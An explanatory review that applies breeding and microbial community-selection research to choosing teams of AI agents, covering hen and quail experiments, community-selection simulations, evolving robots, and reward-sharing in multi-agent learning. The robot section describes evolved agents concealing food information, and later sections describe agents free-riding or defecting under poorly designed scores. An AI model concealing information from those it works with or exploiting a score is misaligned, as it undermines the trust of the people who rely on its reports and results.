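Breeding from the best individuals would backfire in some animal populations but not in others. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* predicts responses for survival time in two types of hen, at a selection intensity of 1. In crossbred hens, individual selection would shorten survival by 8.1 days if cage mates were unrelated, leave it unchanged if they were half-sisters, and lengthen it by 8.1 days if they were full sisters. In purebred hens, it would lengthen survival by 9.7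 days even with unrelated cage mates, because hens whose genes favoured their own survival also had slightly better effects on their cage mates' survival. The review finds no consistent pattern across species. In crossbred hens, birds with genes for long life tend to shorten the lives of others, but in mink, the animals that bite most also receive the most bites.

Group selection also has drawbacks. When social effects are absent and animals live in unrelated pairs, it produces only about 70% of the response that individual selection does. Keeping or rejecting whole families also leads to inbreeding, which limits later progress. When the rules of a contest fix the average result, neither group nor individual selection can raise it. For example, every fight between two animals has one winner and one loser, so breeding cannot make the average animal win more than half its fights.

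### Tests with Japanese quail

Muir tested the theory more directly with quail, in an experiment published in 2005. He kept the birds in groups of 16 and selected them for body weight at six weeks. He spent two generations estimating direct and social effects, then chose parents in one line by total breeding value and in the other by direct breeding value alone. After six generations, the birds in the first line were significantly heavier and slightly fewer of them died. In the second line, weight fell slightly and deaths rose.

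This agrees with Muir's estimates. *Associative Effects* puts them into the formula for unrelated mates and gets 33.7 + 15(−5.5) = −48.8, so selection for heavier birds should produce lighter ones. But the fall in weight was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that selecting on direct effects failed to make the quail heavier, but it is weaker evidence that the selection made them lighter.

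In the second experiment, Muir and colleagues changed only which birds lived together. They again selected for weight at 43 days, using a standard estimate of each bird's breeding value that ignored social effects. Each cage held 16 half-siblings in one line, and birds that all had different fathers in the other. All the birds had intact beaks and got one measured meal a day. A bird that died before weighing counted as zero grams, because most of these deaths came from fighting, pecking or cannibalism.

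The researchers measured progress in mini-generations, each a fifth of a generation. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per mini-generation in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, or about 23 grams and 2 grams over 18 mini-generations. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages.

The family line did better partly because the estimate drew on records from a bird's relatives. When those relatives were also its cage mates, the breeder unintentionally gave some weight to the group's performance. Muir and colleagues calculated that this weight was about 0.23, where 0 is pure individual selection and 1 is full group selection. They also found that with related birds, a weight of only 0.2 should give nearly the full benefit of group selection.

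The mixed line's measured change was slightly positive and too small to tell apart from zero, although *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* calls the response negative in one passage. Muir and colleagues had by then corrected the earlier estimates for a bias. With the corrected figures, the formula for unrelated mates gives 24.6 + 15(−1.2) = 6.6, a weak positive response. Two analyses of the same quail therefore differ on whether individual selection should make the group worse, because the answer depends on a covariance that is hard to estimate.

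In the earlier experiment, selecting on total breeding value, which requires an estimate of the covariance, gained 0.52 grams per mini-generation. The family cages gained more than twice as much without any estimate of social effects, which is a practical argument for housing relatives together.

A breeder can also keep the candidates apart and judge each one by its relatives. In a six-generation programme at a commercial breeding company, Ellen and colleagues kept candidate hens in single cages and chose them by how long their sisters or other relatives survived in family cages. In three of the generations they also bred a line for short survival, and hens from the long-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens from that line. Compared with unselected controls, however, the long-survival hens lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer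 in the sixth. The review attributes some of the difficulty to weak selection and to the strong effect of light, crowding and climate on cannibalism.

### What changes when the group members are copies?

When a developer fills a team with exact copies, r is 1 and the numerator of the formula for individual selection is the variance of total breeding values, which cannot be negative. Muir likewise says in the interview that individual selection among clones is the same as group selection. If every agent in a team has the same weights and the same prompt, a developer who compares teams can use the score of any one member without rewarding harm to the others. The team's average is still the better measure, because it evens out luck. Choosing the best agent within such a team achieves nothing, since its lead over the others was not inherited. Engineers have directly compared identical and mixed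 teams of robots.

Relatedness (r) counts only the inherited differences on which selection can act, so agents running on the same model can still have an r below 1. The market agents of Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, shared a model but inherited different prompts. If a developer mixed such prompts at random into teams, r would be 0 despite the identical weights. Copying the prompts of the highest-scoring agents would then carry the same risk as breeding from the best of nine unrelated hens. The developer could avoid that risk by filling each team with copies of a single prompt, much as Muir gave each family its own cage.

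Agents that work for different owners are harder to fit into the model. Suppose two companies use the same language model to negotiate with each other, one to sell at a high price and the other to buy at a low one. Each company will keep the prompt that gets it the better deal. Neither has a reason to count what the other loses, and there is no joint score to select on. Sharing weights does not help, because the companies have given the two copies opposing goals. Someone would first have to decide what counts as a good result for both companies and persuade them to select on it.

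The total breeding value also leaves out effects on anyone outside the group. It includes a hen's effects on her cage mates, who are the only birds she can peck. But a team of identical agents may deal with customers, rival teams and the public, and a team that gains by harming them will score well unless the developer includes their losses in the score.

Animals bred to live with their own line can also behave differently among strangers. Muir says that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection and the animals' wellbeing improved rapidly. New owners then dropped the lines, calling the pigs "a bunch of pacifists" that lost their fights when mixed with other pigs. But when Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of Muir's chickens, hens from the selected line were no gentler than control hens, although they had fought less in their home cages. Males from the selected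 line were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. A developer who selects teams of copies would therefore have to separately test the copies with unfamiliar agents, because a team's score does little to predict how its members will behave outside it.

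## When does selecting whole groups fail to produce what was selected for?

Wade's beetles and Muir's hens lived with members of their own species, whereas the members of an AI team often do different jobs, such as planning, writing and testing a piece of software. The closest thing biologists have tried to breed is a community of interdependent microbial species, and the results have mostly been weak. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) analysed 13 experiments that included control lines with parents picked at random. The selected communities did about 28% better than the controls on average, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without one experiment, in which the selected communities scored nine times as high as the controls, the average improvement fell to 9%.

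The procedure resembles Wade's. An experimenter grows many small communities, often one per test tube, and scores each as a whole, for example by how much of a pollutant it has broken down. Small samples from the best communities start the next round. The cells divide several times in each round, so natural selection also acts among them.

### Soil from under the largest plants

Swenson, Wilson and Elias published one of the first such experiments in 2000. They grew *Arabidopsis*, a small fast-growing plant, in pots of sterilized soil, and added six grams of living soil to each pot. In an essay for ProSocial World, Wilson says they first mixed the living soil in a kitchen blender, so all the pots began with nearly the same microbes. When the plants had grown, the researchers weighed them. They were selecting the microbes, not the plants, so they started the next set of pots with soil from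 under the largest plants in one line and from under the smallest in another.

The pots soon became different, and only some grew a mat of algae. The experiment ran for 16 generations, according to *Phyto-microbiome to mitigate abiotic stress in crop plants*, and the two lines diverged. Wilson takes this as proof that differences between whole ecosystems can be inherited.

The gap suggests that the soils passed something on. But it does not show that selection made plants larger, because a gap can also open if plants in the low line get smaller. *Translational microbiomes in agriculture* describes a later experiment in which researchers kept soil from under poorly growing plants, and pathogens accumulated in it.

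The response was also erratic. Swenson and colleagues published two studies that year, which Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) summarise together in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*. Selected communities sometimes improved, but so did some controls, and overall performance did not differ significantly from the start. For the experiment on breaking down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline, Yu and colleagues put the advantage of selection over random choice at only 0.2%.

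Swenson's team expected smaller samples of soil to work better, because small samples differ more from one another and so give selection more variation to act on. They compared two sample sizes, one 100 times the size of the other, and the smaller samples did not work better.

### When the winner was only lucky

In *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019) simulated communities of two species, a Helper and a Manufacturer. The Helper digests farm waste and releases a by-product that the Manufacturer needs. The Manufacturer puts a fraction f of its potential growth into making a useful product and the rest into growing. If f is too high, it grows too slowly and dies out. A community makes the most product when f is 0.41, but Manufacturers with a lower f always multiply faster than the others in their community.

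The researchers started with f below 0.41 and ran 100 communities at a time. Each community began with about 100 cells and grew to about 7,000 before the researchers measured its product. Production fell to zero when they chose parent communities at random, and barely rose when they bred from the very best ones.

The winners had mostly been lucky. In one round, the community that made the most product had Manufacturers with a below-average f. It won because it had started with more cells than usual and a larger share of Helpers, so the by-product built up sooner. Starting numbers also vary by chance in real laboratories, where someone who tries to pipette 100 cells may get 70 or 130. A community's offspring don't inherit these advantages, because the experimenter resets the number of cells every round and the ratio of the two species returns to its usual value as a community grows.

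Communities also resemble their parents less than single-species groups do, because several species have to be passed on intact. Suppose half the cells of each species have stopped contributing by the end of a round, and each new group is founded by one cell from each species. The chance that all the founders are contributors is 50% with one species, 25% with two, and about 3% with five.

Xie and colleagues also found two mistakes that would reward unintended strategies. If the experimenter scores communities by product per Manufacturer cell, selection keeps raising f and the Manufacturers can die out. If the experimenter dilutes every winning community by the same factor, bigger communities leave bigger offspring, and selection favours large starting populations over productive cells.

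Selecting each species separately did not solve the problem. When the researchers selected groups of Manufacturers alone, with plenty of by-product, f settled at 0.13, the best value for a Manufacturer without Helpers but far below the 0.41 that suits the community. A developer who tunes each agent alone and then combines them could make the same mistake.

These results come from simulations of two species. *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, a commentary on the simulations, points out that natural communities contain far more species and that their interactions are mostly unknown.

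### When growth undoes selection

A community can also fail because its useful members grow slowly. Lee, Shou and Park (2025), in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, modelled communities of fast-growing and slow-growing cells. The experimenter wants a particular mix, and each round breeds from the community that comes closest to it. Ignoring mutation, the average share of fast growers changes during a round according to:

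f′ = fW / (1 − f + fW)

f is the share of fast growers at the start of the round (not the Manufacturer's f), and f′ is the share at the end. W is the factor by which the ratio of fast to slow cells increases over the round. In the main simulations, fast cells grew 6% faster than slow ones, which makes W about 1.15. The share of fast growers then rises most in communities that start near an even mix. It goes from 50% to 53.6% in one round, compared with 10% to 11.4% and 90% to 91.2%.

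In Lee and colleagues' study, selection among ten communities, each founded with 1,000 cells, could never reach a target of 50% fast growers. The communities settled at about 70% wherever they began. A target of 90% was always reachable. A target of 10% was reachable only when the starting share of fast growers was low enough, and communities that began at 45% ended near 70%.

Such drift doesn't occur in an agent team with a fixed list of members, but it could occur in a system that makes extra copies of whichever agents finish first. Quick, careless agents might then crowd out slow, careful ones during a task, even if the developer always copied the team with the best balance.

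Chance differences between communities helped selection in this model, although they hindered it in Xie's. A community that happened to start with more slow growers passed them on, so the experimenter could build on that difference. The effect of chance differences therefore depends on whether the next generation inherits them. Xie and colleagues suggest checking early whether high-scoring communities have high-scoring offspring. A developer could similarly rerun the winning team unchanged and see how much of its lead remains.

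### The case for a neutral control

A community may improve round after round for reasons other than selection. In *Selection pressure on the rhizosphere microbiome can alter nitrogen use efficiency*, Garcia, Gannett and colleagues (2022) grew *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip, for nine generations. In one line, they started each generation with soil from the four of 15 pots that had the heaviest plants. In another, they used soil from four pots picked at random. They always gave a third set of pots the original microbes from a freezer.

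| Ninth generation, compared with the frozen microbes | Plant weight above ground |
|---|---|
| Soil from the heaviest plants | 36% higher |
| Soil picked at random | 38% higher |

Repeatedly moving soil from pot to pot was enough to make the plants larger, perhaps because the microbes adapted to the pots. Without the random line, the experiment would have looked like a clear success. Wade's unselected beetle colonies changed just as much, though they shrank.

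The result for seed yield is less clear. Yield was 62% higher with selected soil than with the frozen microbes, which Garcia and colleagues credit to selection, but it did not differ significantly between selected and random soil. Selection did not produce heavier plants, which was what the researchers had selected for, but it did have some effect, because the bacteria in the two lines became distinct by the sixth generation and the plants' nitrogen chemistry differed.

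A selection experiment needs a neutral control even when heritability is high. In *Effects of microbial evolution dominate those of experimental host-mediated indirect selection*, researchers selected the microbes of flies for how quickly the flies became adults. Parent and offspring averages correlated at 0.92, and keeping the fastest third gave a selection differential of 6.8 hours per round. The researchers calculated that under ideal conditions development could have shortened by more than a day. But the microbes' own evolution had a larger effect than the researchers' selection, and by Yu and colleagues' figures, the selected lines ended within 2% of the random controls.

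The lack of a random line also limits the cereal study *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*. It was published in November 2026 and reports eight generations of selection on oats and barley. The researchers grew eight to ten plots of each crop at a time, in a greenhouse in winter and a field in summer, and sowed the next generation with seed from the plot that produced the most protein.

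By the end of the experiment, field plots of barley and oats yielded more grain and protein than those of the first field generation, though the gains were slowing. Barley also improved relative to commercial varieties grown nearby, but oats did not. Yields in the greenhouse fell. The plants grew fewer roots, which fits the idea that selecting whole plots reduces wasteful competition below ground. But they also grew taller, and taller plants can shade their neighbours more.

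The researchers note that, besides the random line, they also lacked a line bred from the best individual plants, which would show whether choosing whole plots works better than ordinary breeding. All the seed came from a single plot every time, so the experiment followed only one line of descent in each crop, and chance could have shaped the result.

A developer evolving agent teams can cheaply run a second population as a neutral control, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their market agents.

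### Controlled seeding

When Xie and colleagues gave every new community a fixed amount of each species, as a cell-sorting machine could do, production rose nearly to its maximum. Fixing only the total amount or only the ratio did not work.

Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, simulated 21 communities, each starting with four species from a pool of 15, and scored them on how well they broke down ten toxins. The seven best supplied the next round. Their new method separated the species in the winners, swapped some in or out, and rebuilt communities with equal numbers of each species. They compared this with diluting each winner separately and with mixing all the winners together.

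| How the next communities were made | Change in the best score over 50 rounds | Change over 25 more rounds without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute each winner separately | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mix the winners, then dilute | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Separate the species and rebuild | +0.22 | −0.21 |

Rebuilding found the best of all 32,767 possible combinations in 17 of 50 runs. But almost all of the gain disappeared once the researchers stopped resetting the numbers of each species. They had selected communities that worked well when every species started in equal numbers, and without the resets those numbers became unequal.

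In one of the clearer successes, Arias-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in the laboratory, using 11 species of bacteria and a polluting metalworking fluid. They ran 29 four-species communities for 18 weekly rounds and lowered the score of any community in which a species died out. The five best communities broke down 62% of the pollutant at the start and 73% at the end, while the five best in a control line, where communities were chosen at random, ended at 63%.

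Even so, the winning community included a free rider, *Aeromonas caviae*. It broke down only 11% of the pollutant alone and cut a good partner's performance from 50% to 13%. Removing it from the fourth-best community raised that community's score from 30% to 47%. The researchers also found a pair of species that did at least as well as the winning community of four. One of the pair broke down only 2% alone, so testing each species by itself would not have revealed its value.

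Controlled seeding is easy with agents, because a developer can start every team with exact copies of the chosen members. But the teams may then work well only from a fresh start. If deployed agents will keep memories or get new teammates, the developer should score teams under those conditions. Removing each member in turn and scoring the team again would help find free riders. If there are few possible teams, it may be simpler to test them all. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues note that their 1,044 measurements would have been enough to test each of their 174 usable combinations six times.

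### Group size, group number and mixing

In Lee and colleagues' model, smaller founding groups helped, and the experimenter could reach any mix with 700 founding cells or fewer. But Swenson's smaller soil samples brought no such benefit, and a very small sample can lose a species. For agents, this favours small teams only if each still includes every role it needs. A developer can also make teams differ on purpose instead of relying on chance differences between samples.

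The evidence on whether running more groups helps is mixed. Across Yu and colleagues' 13 experiments, having ten more communities per line was associated with a response to selection more than a quarter larger. In Lee and colleagues' model, more communities helped only slightly. Vessman and colleagues found that the size of the species pool mattered more than the number of communities. Developers may therefore gain more from trying new kinds of agent than from running many more teams built from the same few kinds.

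Mixing the winning groups together usually makes results worse. Yu and colleagues estimate that it lowered the selected communities' results by about a third relative to random controls, after allowing for other differences between experiments. Mixing removes differences between groups and also breaks up combinations that worked. When Arias-Sánchez and colleagues grew all 11 species together, the mixture did worse than some species alone. Developers will therefore usually do better to copy a successful team whole. Occasionally swapping a member can still help. Vessman and colleagues' best method depended on such swaps, though too many lowered the scores.

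Selecting less strictly can help when luck affects the scores. Xie and colleagues got some improvement when the ten best communities each founded ten new ones, but breeding from only the best two failed. After they removed the luck with controlled seeding, strict selection worked better, as it did in Lee and colleagues' model. When Xie's group added measurement errors of 10%, they needed both controlled seeding and more winners. Agent scores are noisy too, so a developer should run each team several times and copy more than one winner.

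The length of each round also matters. In Lee and colleagues' model, longer growth gave fast growers more time to take over. Xie and colleagues found that a slightly longer round could help, because communities with an unlucky start caught up once the others had used up their food. Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019), in *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, worked in the laboratory with microbes that digest chitin, the material of insect and crab shells, and succeeded only by repeatedly adjusting the time between transfers. An agent task should likewise be long enough that a slow start doesn't decide the score, but a longer task also gives agents that multiply quickly more time to take over a team.

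## What did robots and simulated agents evolve when their teams were scored?

Engineers can easily make an exact copy of a robot's controller, which biologists can't easily do with a microbial community. They can fill a team with ten copies of one controller or with ten different ones, and they can breed from the best robots or from the best teams. Researchers at EPFL and the University of Lausanne, in Switzerland, compared these options in experiments published between 2007 and 2011. The level of selection (robot or team) and the make-up of the teams largely determined whether the robots' signals were honest.

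### Robots with a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. Food and poison stood near opposite corners, and both gave off the same red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, the robot gained a point if it was on food and lost one if it was on poison.

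Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. The light itself didn't put a robot at a disadvantage, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

The controller was a small neural network with 30 connections, whose strengths were the robot's genes. These strengths started at random, so nothing in the first robots linked the blue light to food or poison. Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. In each generation the researchers kept 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their genes. In half of the treatments they kept the 200 best individuals, and in the other half they kept every member of the 20 best colonies. They also varied relatedness (r). For identical teams (r = 1), they made 100 new controllers and copied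 each ten times. For unrelated teams (r = 0), they made 1,000 different controllers and assigned them to colonies at random.

This gave four treatments, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. They also ran all four with the blue lights disabled to measure how signalling affected performance.

| Team mates | Parents | Score with lights disabled | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Highest | Useful signals, higher score |
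| Identical | Best individuals | Middle | Useful signals, higher score |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Lowest | Useful signals, higher score |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Middle | Lights mostly away from food, lower score |

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues report in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* that working lights raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7% in the first three treatments, which had identical team mates, colony selection or both. In the fourth treatment, which had neither, working lights lowered scores by 4.7%. Either condition was therefore enough to produce useful signals.

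### Two signalling systems, one better than the other

Identical robots under colony selection evolved two signals. In 12 of the 20 runs they lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. The food signallers scored 259.6 on average and the poison signallers 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling at the food works better because a robot can keep its light on while it feeds, and because the blue light stays visible when feeding robots block the red light.

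None of the eight populations that signalled poison switched to the better system of signalling food in the last 200 generations. To switch, the robots had to start both lighting up at the food and approaching blue light, and any population that made only one of these changes scored worse. A robot that lit up at the food would have repelled its team mates, which still avoided blue light, and a robot that approached blue light would have driven into poison.

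Populations that signalled poison less consistently found it easier to switch to signalling food. Under colony selection, identical robots lit up 82.3% of the time that they detected poison. In the other two treatments where useful signals evolved, poison signallers lit up only 18.3% and 24.0% of the time, and four of those populations later switched to signalling food. Agents that evolve their own signals could also get stuck with a poor system, and scoring whole teams would not necessarily help them switch. Repeating the evolution from different starting points, as these researchers did, at least shows whether a better system exists.

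### Why colony selection did worst without lights

With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest, although their parents came from the best colonies. Finding food without signals depends mostly on a robot's own skill, and the average score of ten unrelated robots is a poor guide to the skill of any one of them. Colony selection therefore let poor foragers in strong colonies reproduce instead of good foragers in weak ones. Breeding theory predicts that colony selection would have made only 1/√10, or about 32%, of the progress that individual selection made if the robots had not affected one another.

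Floreano and colleagues give another reason, which is that their breeding method broke up any ten robots that worked well together. After choosing the best teams, they mated the members with robots from other teams and regrouped the offspring at random. They did this because breeding within teams would soon have made teammates alike and turned the unrelated treatment into the related one. Goodnight's migrant pool, which mixes beetles from all the chosen groups, also breaks up groups that work well together.

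Teams of identical robots had neither problem. A colony's average score combined ten measurements of the same controller, and copying that controller reproduced the whole team. Colony selection also beat individual selection in identical teams, presumably because averaging reduced the effect of luck.

Honest light signals did not fully make up for the weakness of colony selection in unrelated teams, which scored about the same as unrelated robots that were selected individually and did not share information. A team can therefore become more cooperative and still perform no better than a selfish one if the way it is bred keeps its members from improving in other respects.

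### Did the robots learn to deceive?

The 2007 paper called the behaviour of the unrelated, individually selected robots deceptive, because they lit up far from food while most populations were still attracted to blue light. National Geographic covered a later experiment under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but that experiment supports a less dramatic account.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first forced every robot to flash its blue light at random, with the light on half the time. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so their lights revealed its position even though no robot was signalling it. After the ninth generation, robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

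The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. To measure how much it revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them from most to least blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are these proportions, the uncertainty H and the information I are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 when its position relative to the light is always the same. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, the value it would have if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

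Robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors, so those that stayed dark there left more offspring. The information that the robots' light carried about the food's location fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. By the end, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food.

But the light always gave some information about where the food was. As it revealed less, robots responded to it less, so lighting up at the food harmed a robot less. Selection against lighting up there weakened, and random mutations kept the behaviour from disappearing. In the last ten generations, 11.2% of robots still had their lights on for more than half of their time at the food. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth, lighting up at the food became a third less common. The light revealed no less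 about the food's location, however, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered there.

In the doctoral thesis *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) concludes that these robots concealed information but did not evolve to deceive one another. Mitri argues that they were attracted to blue light because it still gave slightly useful information, and that performance fell because 2.3% of the robots responded to it unusually strongly, by approaching or avoiding it. These few robots scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for the best group. But that would lower the overall average by only about 2%, so they probably explain about half of the 4.7% loss.

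Concealment can be harder to notice than false signals because there is no false statement to check, and counting signals does not reveal it either. The thesis also describes populations of eight-robot groups that evolved under individual selection at five levels of relatedness. As relatedness rose, signals became more reliable and performance improved. When Mitri made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the benefit had come through the signals. Robots used their lights about equally often at every level of relatedness, but they differed in where they used them. Someone checking a team of software agents would similarly learn little from counting their messages, and would need to test whether the messages help the agents that receive them.

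### A test of Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, predicts that helping will spread when relatedness, r, exceeds c/b. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested this with simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, its neural network determined whether it kept the reward, worth c, or shared it. A shared reward was worth b in total, divided equally among the seven other robots in the group, and the robot that delivered the item got nothing. Robots left offspring in proportion to their own scores, so there was no group selection.

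The researchers set each group's relatedness, r, by choosing how many of its robots were clones with the same controller. A group with three copies of one controller, three of another and two of a third had an r of about 0.25, because a robot's randomly chosen group mate was its clone a quarter of the time. Groups split six, one and one had an r of about 0.54, and groups split seven and one had an r of 0.75.

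The three-clone group shows why the rule works. Suppose a shared item is worth b = 1, so each of the other seven robots gets 1/7. A robot with two clones in the group passes 2/7 to copies of its own controller, and a robot with one clone passes 1/7. The average over the eight robots is 0.25. If a robot gives up less than 0.25 by sharing, its controller gains more through its copies than it loses, so sharing spreads. If it gives up more, sharing dies out. The shares that go to unrelated group mates do not help the controller spread on average, because those robots are no more likely than the rest of the population to carry it.

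Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b), and evolved 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations under each combination. The robots started by sharing about half of their items. They ended up sharing nearly all of them when r was greater than c/b, and nearly none when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average stayed near one half but individual populations drifted far apart, as one would expect if sharing gave neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

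The result was not guaranteed, because the usual derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently, and neither was true of these robots. A single mutation of moderate size changed performance by more than 25% in over 40% of the robots tested. The effect of a mutation depended on another gene in nearly 60% of cases.

MIT Technology Review reported that the biologist Martin Nowak, a critic of Hamilton's rule, objected that the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions for real organisms. The experiment also simplified nature by making a shared item always worth the same, however many other robots were sharing. The value of help often changes as more agents give it. For example, the second agent to check a program for errors will usually find fewer new ones than the first. If b changes as helping spreads, a single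 threshold for r is no longer enough.

The objection matters less to a developer who only needs the rule to hold for artificial agents. But the developer would have to estimate c and b, which the researchers could set themselves.

Robots may evolve to avoid helping partners they are not related to. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots with no memory of the past evolved in pairs. Those paired with clones evolved to help each other often, while those paired with strangers evolved to help less than they would have by chance.

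Relatedness can also arise without anyone arranging it. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that learn from one another and can reduce their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. Software agents that copy prompts or strategies from their neighbours might become related in the same way.

### How much cooperation does the task need?

Some tasks produce cooperation even when group mates are unrelated. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments in which ten robots pushed tokens to a wall. A robot could push a small token alone and get one point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push and gave one point to every member of the group. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs.

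When both small and large tokens were present, unrelated robots specialised in pushing the small ones, because a large token was harder to move and gave the robots pushing it no more reward. Groups of clones mainly pushed the large tokens, even though this put the robots doing the pushing at a disadvantage. Cooperation broke down when robots could gain more by working alone. A developer could therefore check whether the task rewards agents for anything other than cooperating before looking for a way to breed cooperation.

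*Evolution of Altruistic Robots* gives a similar example with 20 simulated ants. An ant that carried a small item home got 1 point. Two ants could carry a large item worth 16 points, which the whole team shared equally, so each member got 0.8. Carrying a large item therefore earned an ant 0.2 points less than carrying a small one, and an ant that did nothing got the same 0.8. Under individual selection, fewer than 10% of the ants in unrelated teams concentrated on large items. Team selection made such ants much more common, but the unrelated teams still scored no better than the selfish ones, as with the robots' lights.

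Floreano and colleagues recommend using teams of identical members and selecting whole teams for tasks where helping lowers the helper's own fitness. One advantage is that nobody has to work out what each member contributed. But in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) compared the same four treatments on three foraging tasks and found that the best one depended on how much cooperation the task required. They did not test tasks that benefit from specialists.

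Waibel and colleagues point out that robots with the same genes can still behave differently if their circumstances or experience differ, much as cells in one body do. Copies of a language model could likewise divide up a job, each responding to the part it receives.

### Free-riding under a shared reward

Unlike the robots in these experiments, which kept the same controller all their lives, agents trained by reinforcement learning change their behavior as they learn. If each agent is rewarded only for its own success, it usually learns to defect in a social dilemma.

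One remedy is to give every member the same reward, based on the team's result, so that an agent no longer gains by taking from its teammates. But a member that did nothing gets as much reward as those that did the work, so it may learn to keep doing nothing. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out who earned a shared reward.

Suppose an agent adds 10 points to its team's score by working, while the combined output of its teammates varies with a standard deviation of 30. The agent would have to try working and idling about 70 times each before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error. Larger teams usually vary more, so the agent needs even more attempts. If working also has a downside for the agent, idling may be better for it even after it has learned how much its work adds to the team's score, as in the public goods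 game.

Selection has a similar problem when team members differ. It copies an idle member of a winning team along with the rest, as it did with the free-riding bacterium in the pollution experiment. When all members are copies of one controller, an idle controller makes the whole team idle, so the team loses.

### Evolving what agents find rewarding

In 2018, before agents were built on large language models, Wang and colleagues tried to get round this by evolving the rewards themselves. They used two five-player games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source. Cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, so agents ruin the supply if they quickly pick everything.

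Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards:

total reward = apples and penalties + u(f)

The first part came from the game, where an agent lost 1 point for "tagging" another and 50 for being tagged. In the second part, f was a list of how well each player had recently done or expected to do, and u was a tiny neural network that turned this list into an extra reward or penalty. Depending on its settings, u could make an agent learn as if it benefited from others' success or as if it suffered from inequality.

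Each agent had two parts, a policy that chose its actions and a reward network that shaped what the policy learned. Wang and colleagues evolved them separately, scoring each policy by what its own agent earned and each reward network by what all five players earned together. In each game, the five players had different policies but the same reward network. In the terms used for the robots, the players were identical in what they found rewarding but could differ in skill.

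Wang and colleagues report that this method resolved the dilemmas without anyone designing the extra reward by hand. However, they did choose the network's inputs. They gave it a list of how everyone was doing, which made concern for others easy to evolve. It is unclear whether such concern would have evolved from less convenient information.

They also tested a method that grouped cooperative agents with one another and selfish ones with one another. This requires a reliable sign of cooperation, which is not usually available. In Cleanup, they used the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, they rated an agent as more cooperative the less it earned relative to the group's average, so an agent that was bad at picking apples would also have been rated as cooperative.

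### Scoring a team by its weakest member

A team's total can be high even when one member does very well and the others get almost nothing. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared three ways of scoring a team of four simulated agents that collected food on a grid. Every member received the same score, which was the team's average, the amount held by its best member, or the amount held by its worst. Agents could also hand food to one another and signal with beeps. The researchers evolved the agents for 50,000 generations, in teams of clones or teams of randomly chosen agents, and repeated each experiment 40 times.

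Groups of clones collected the most food when they were scored by their average or by their weakest member, with no significant difference between the two. They shared the food much more evenly when the weakest member set the score, because only that score rewarded an even distribution. Scoring by the best member concentrated the food in one agent, and the others either stayed out of its way or gave it what they had collected.

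The researchers got similar results with reinforcement learning on a smaller grid, where a single policy controlling all four agents did better than four separate ones. In a second task, crossing an intersection, scoring teams by their weakest member again gave more even results.

Schossau and colleagues say that agents trained in this way do better than purely selfish ones, but their three scoring methods do not test this directly. Every agent received a score for the group, even in the mixed teams, so there were no agents scored only on their own food to compare against.

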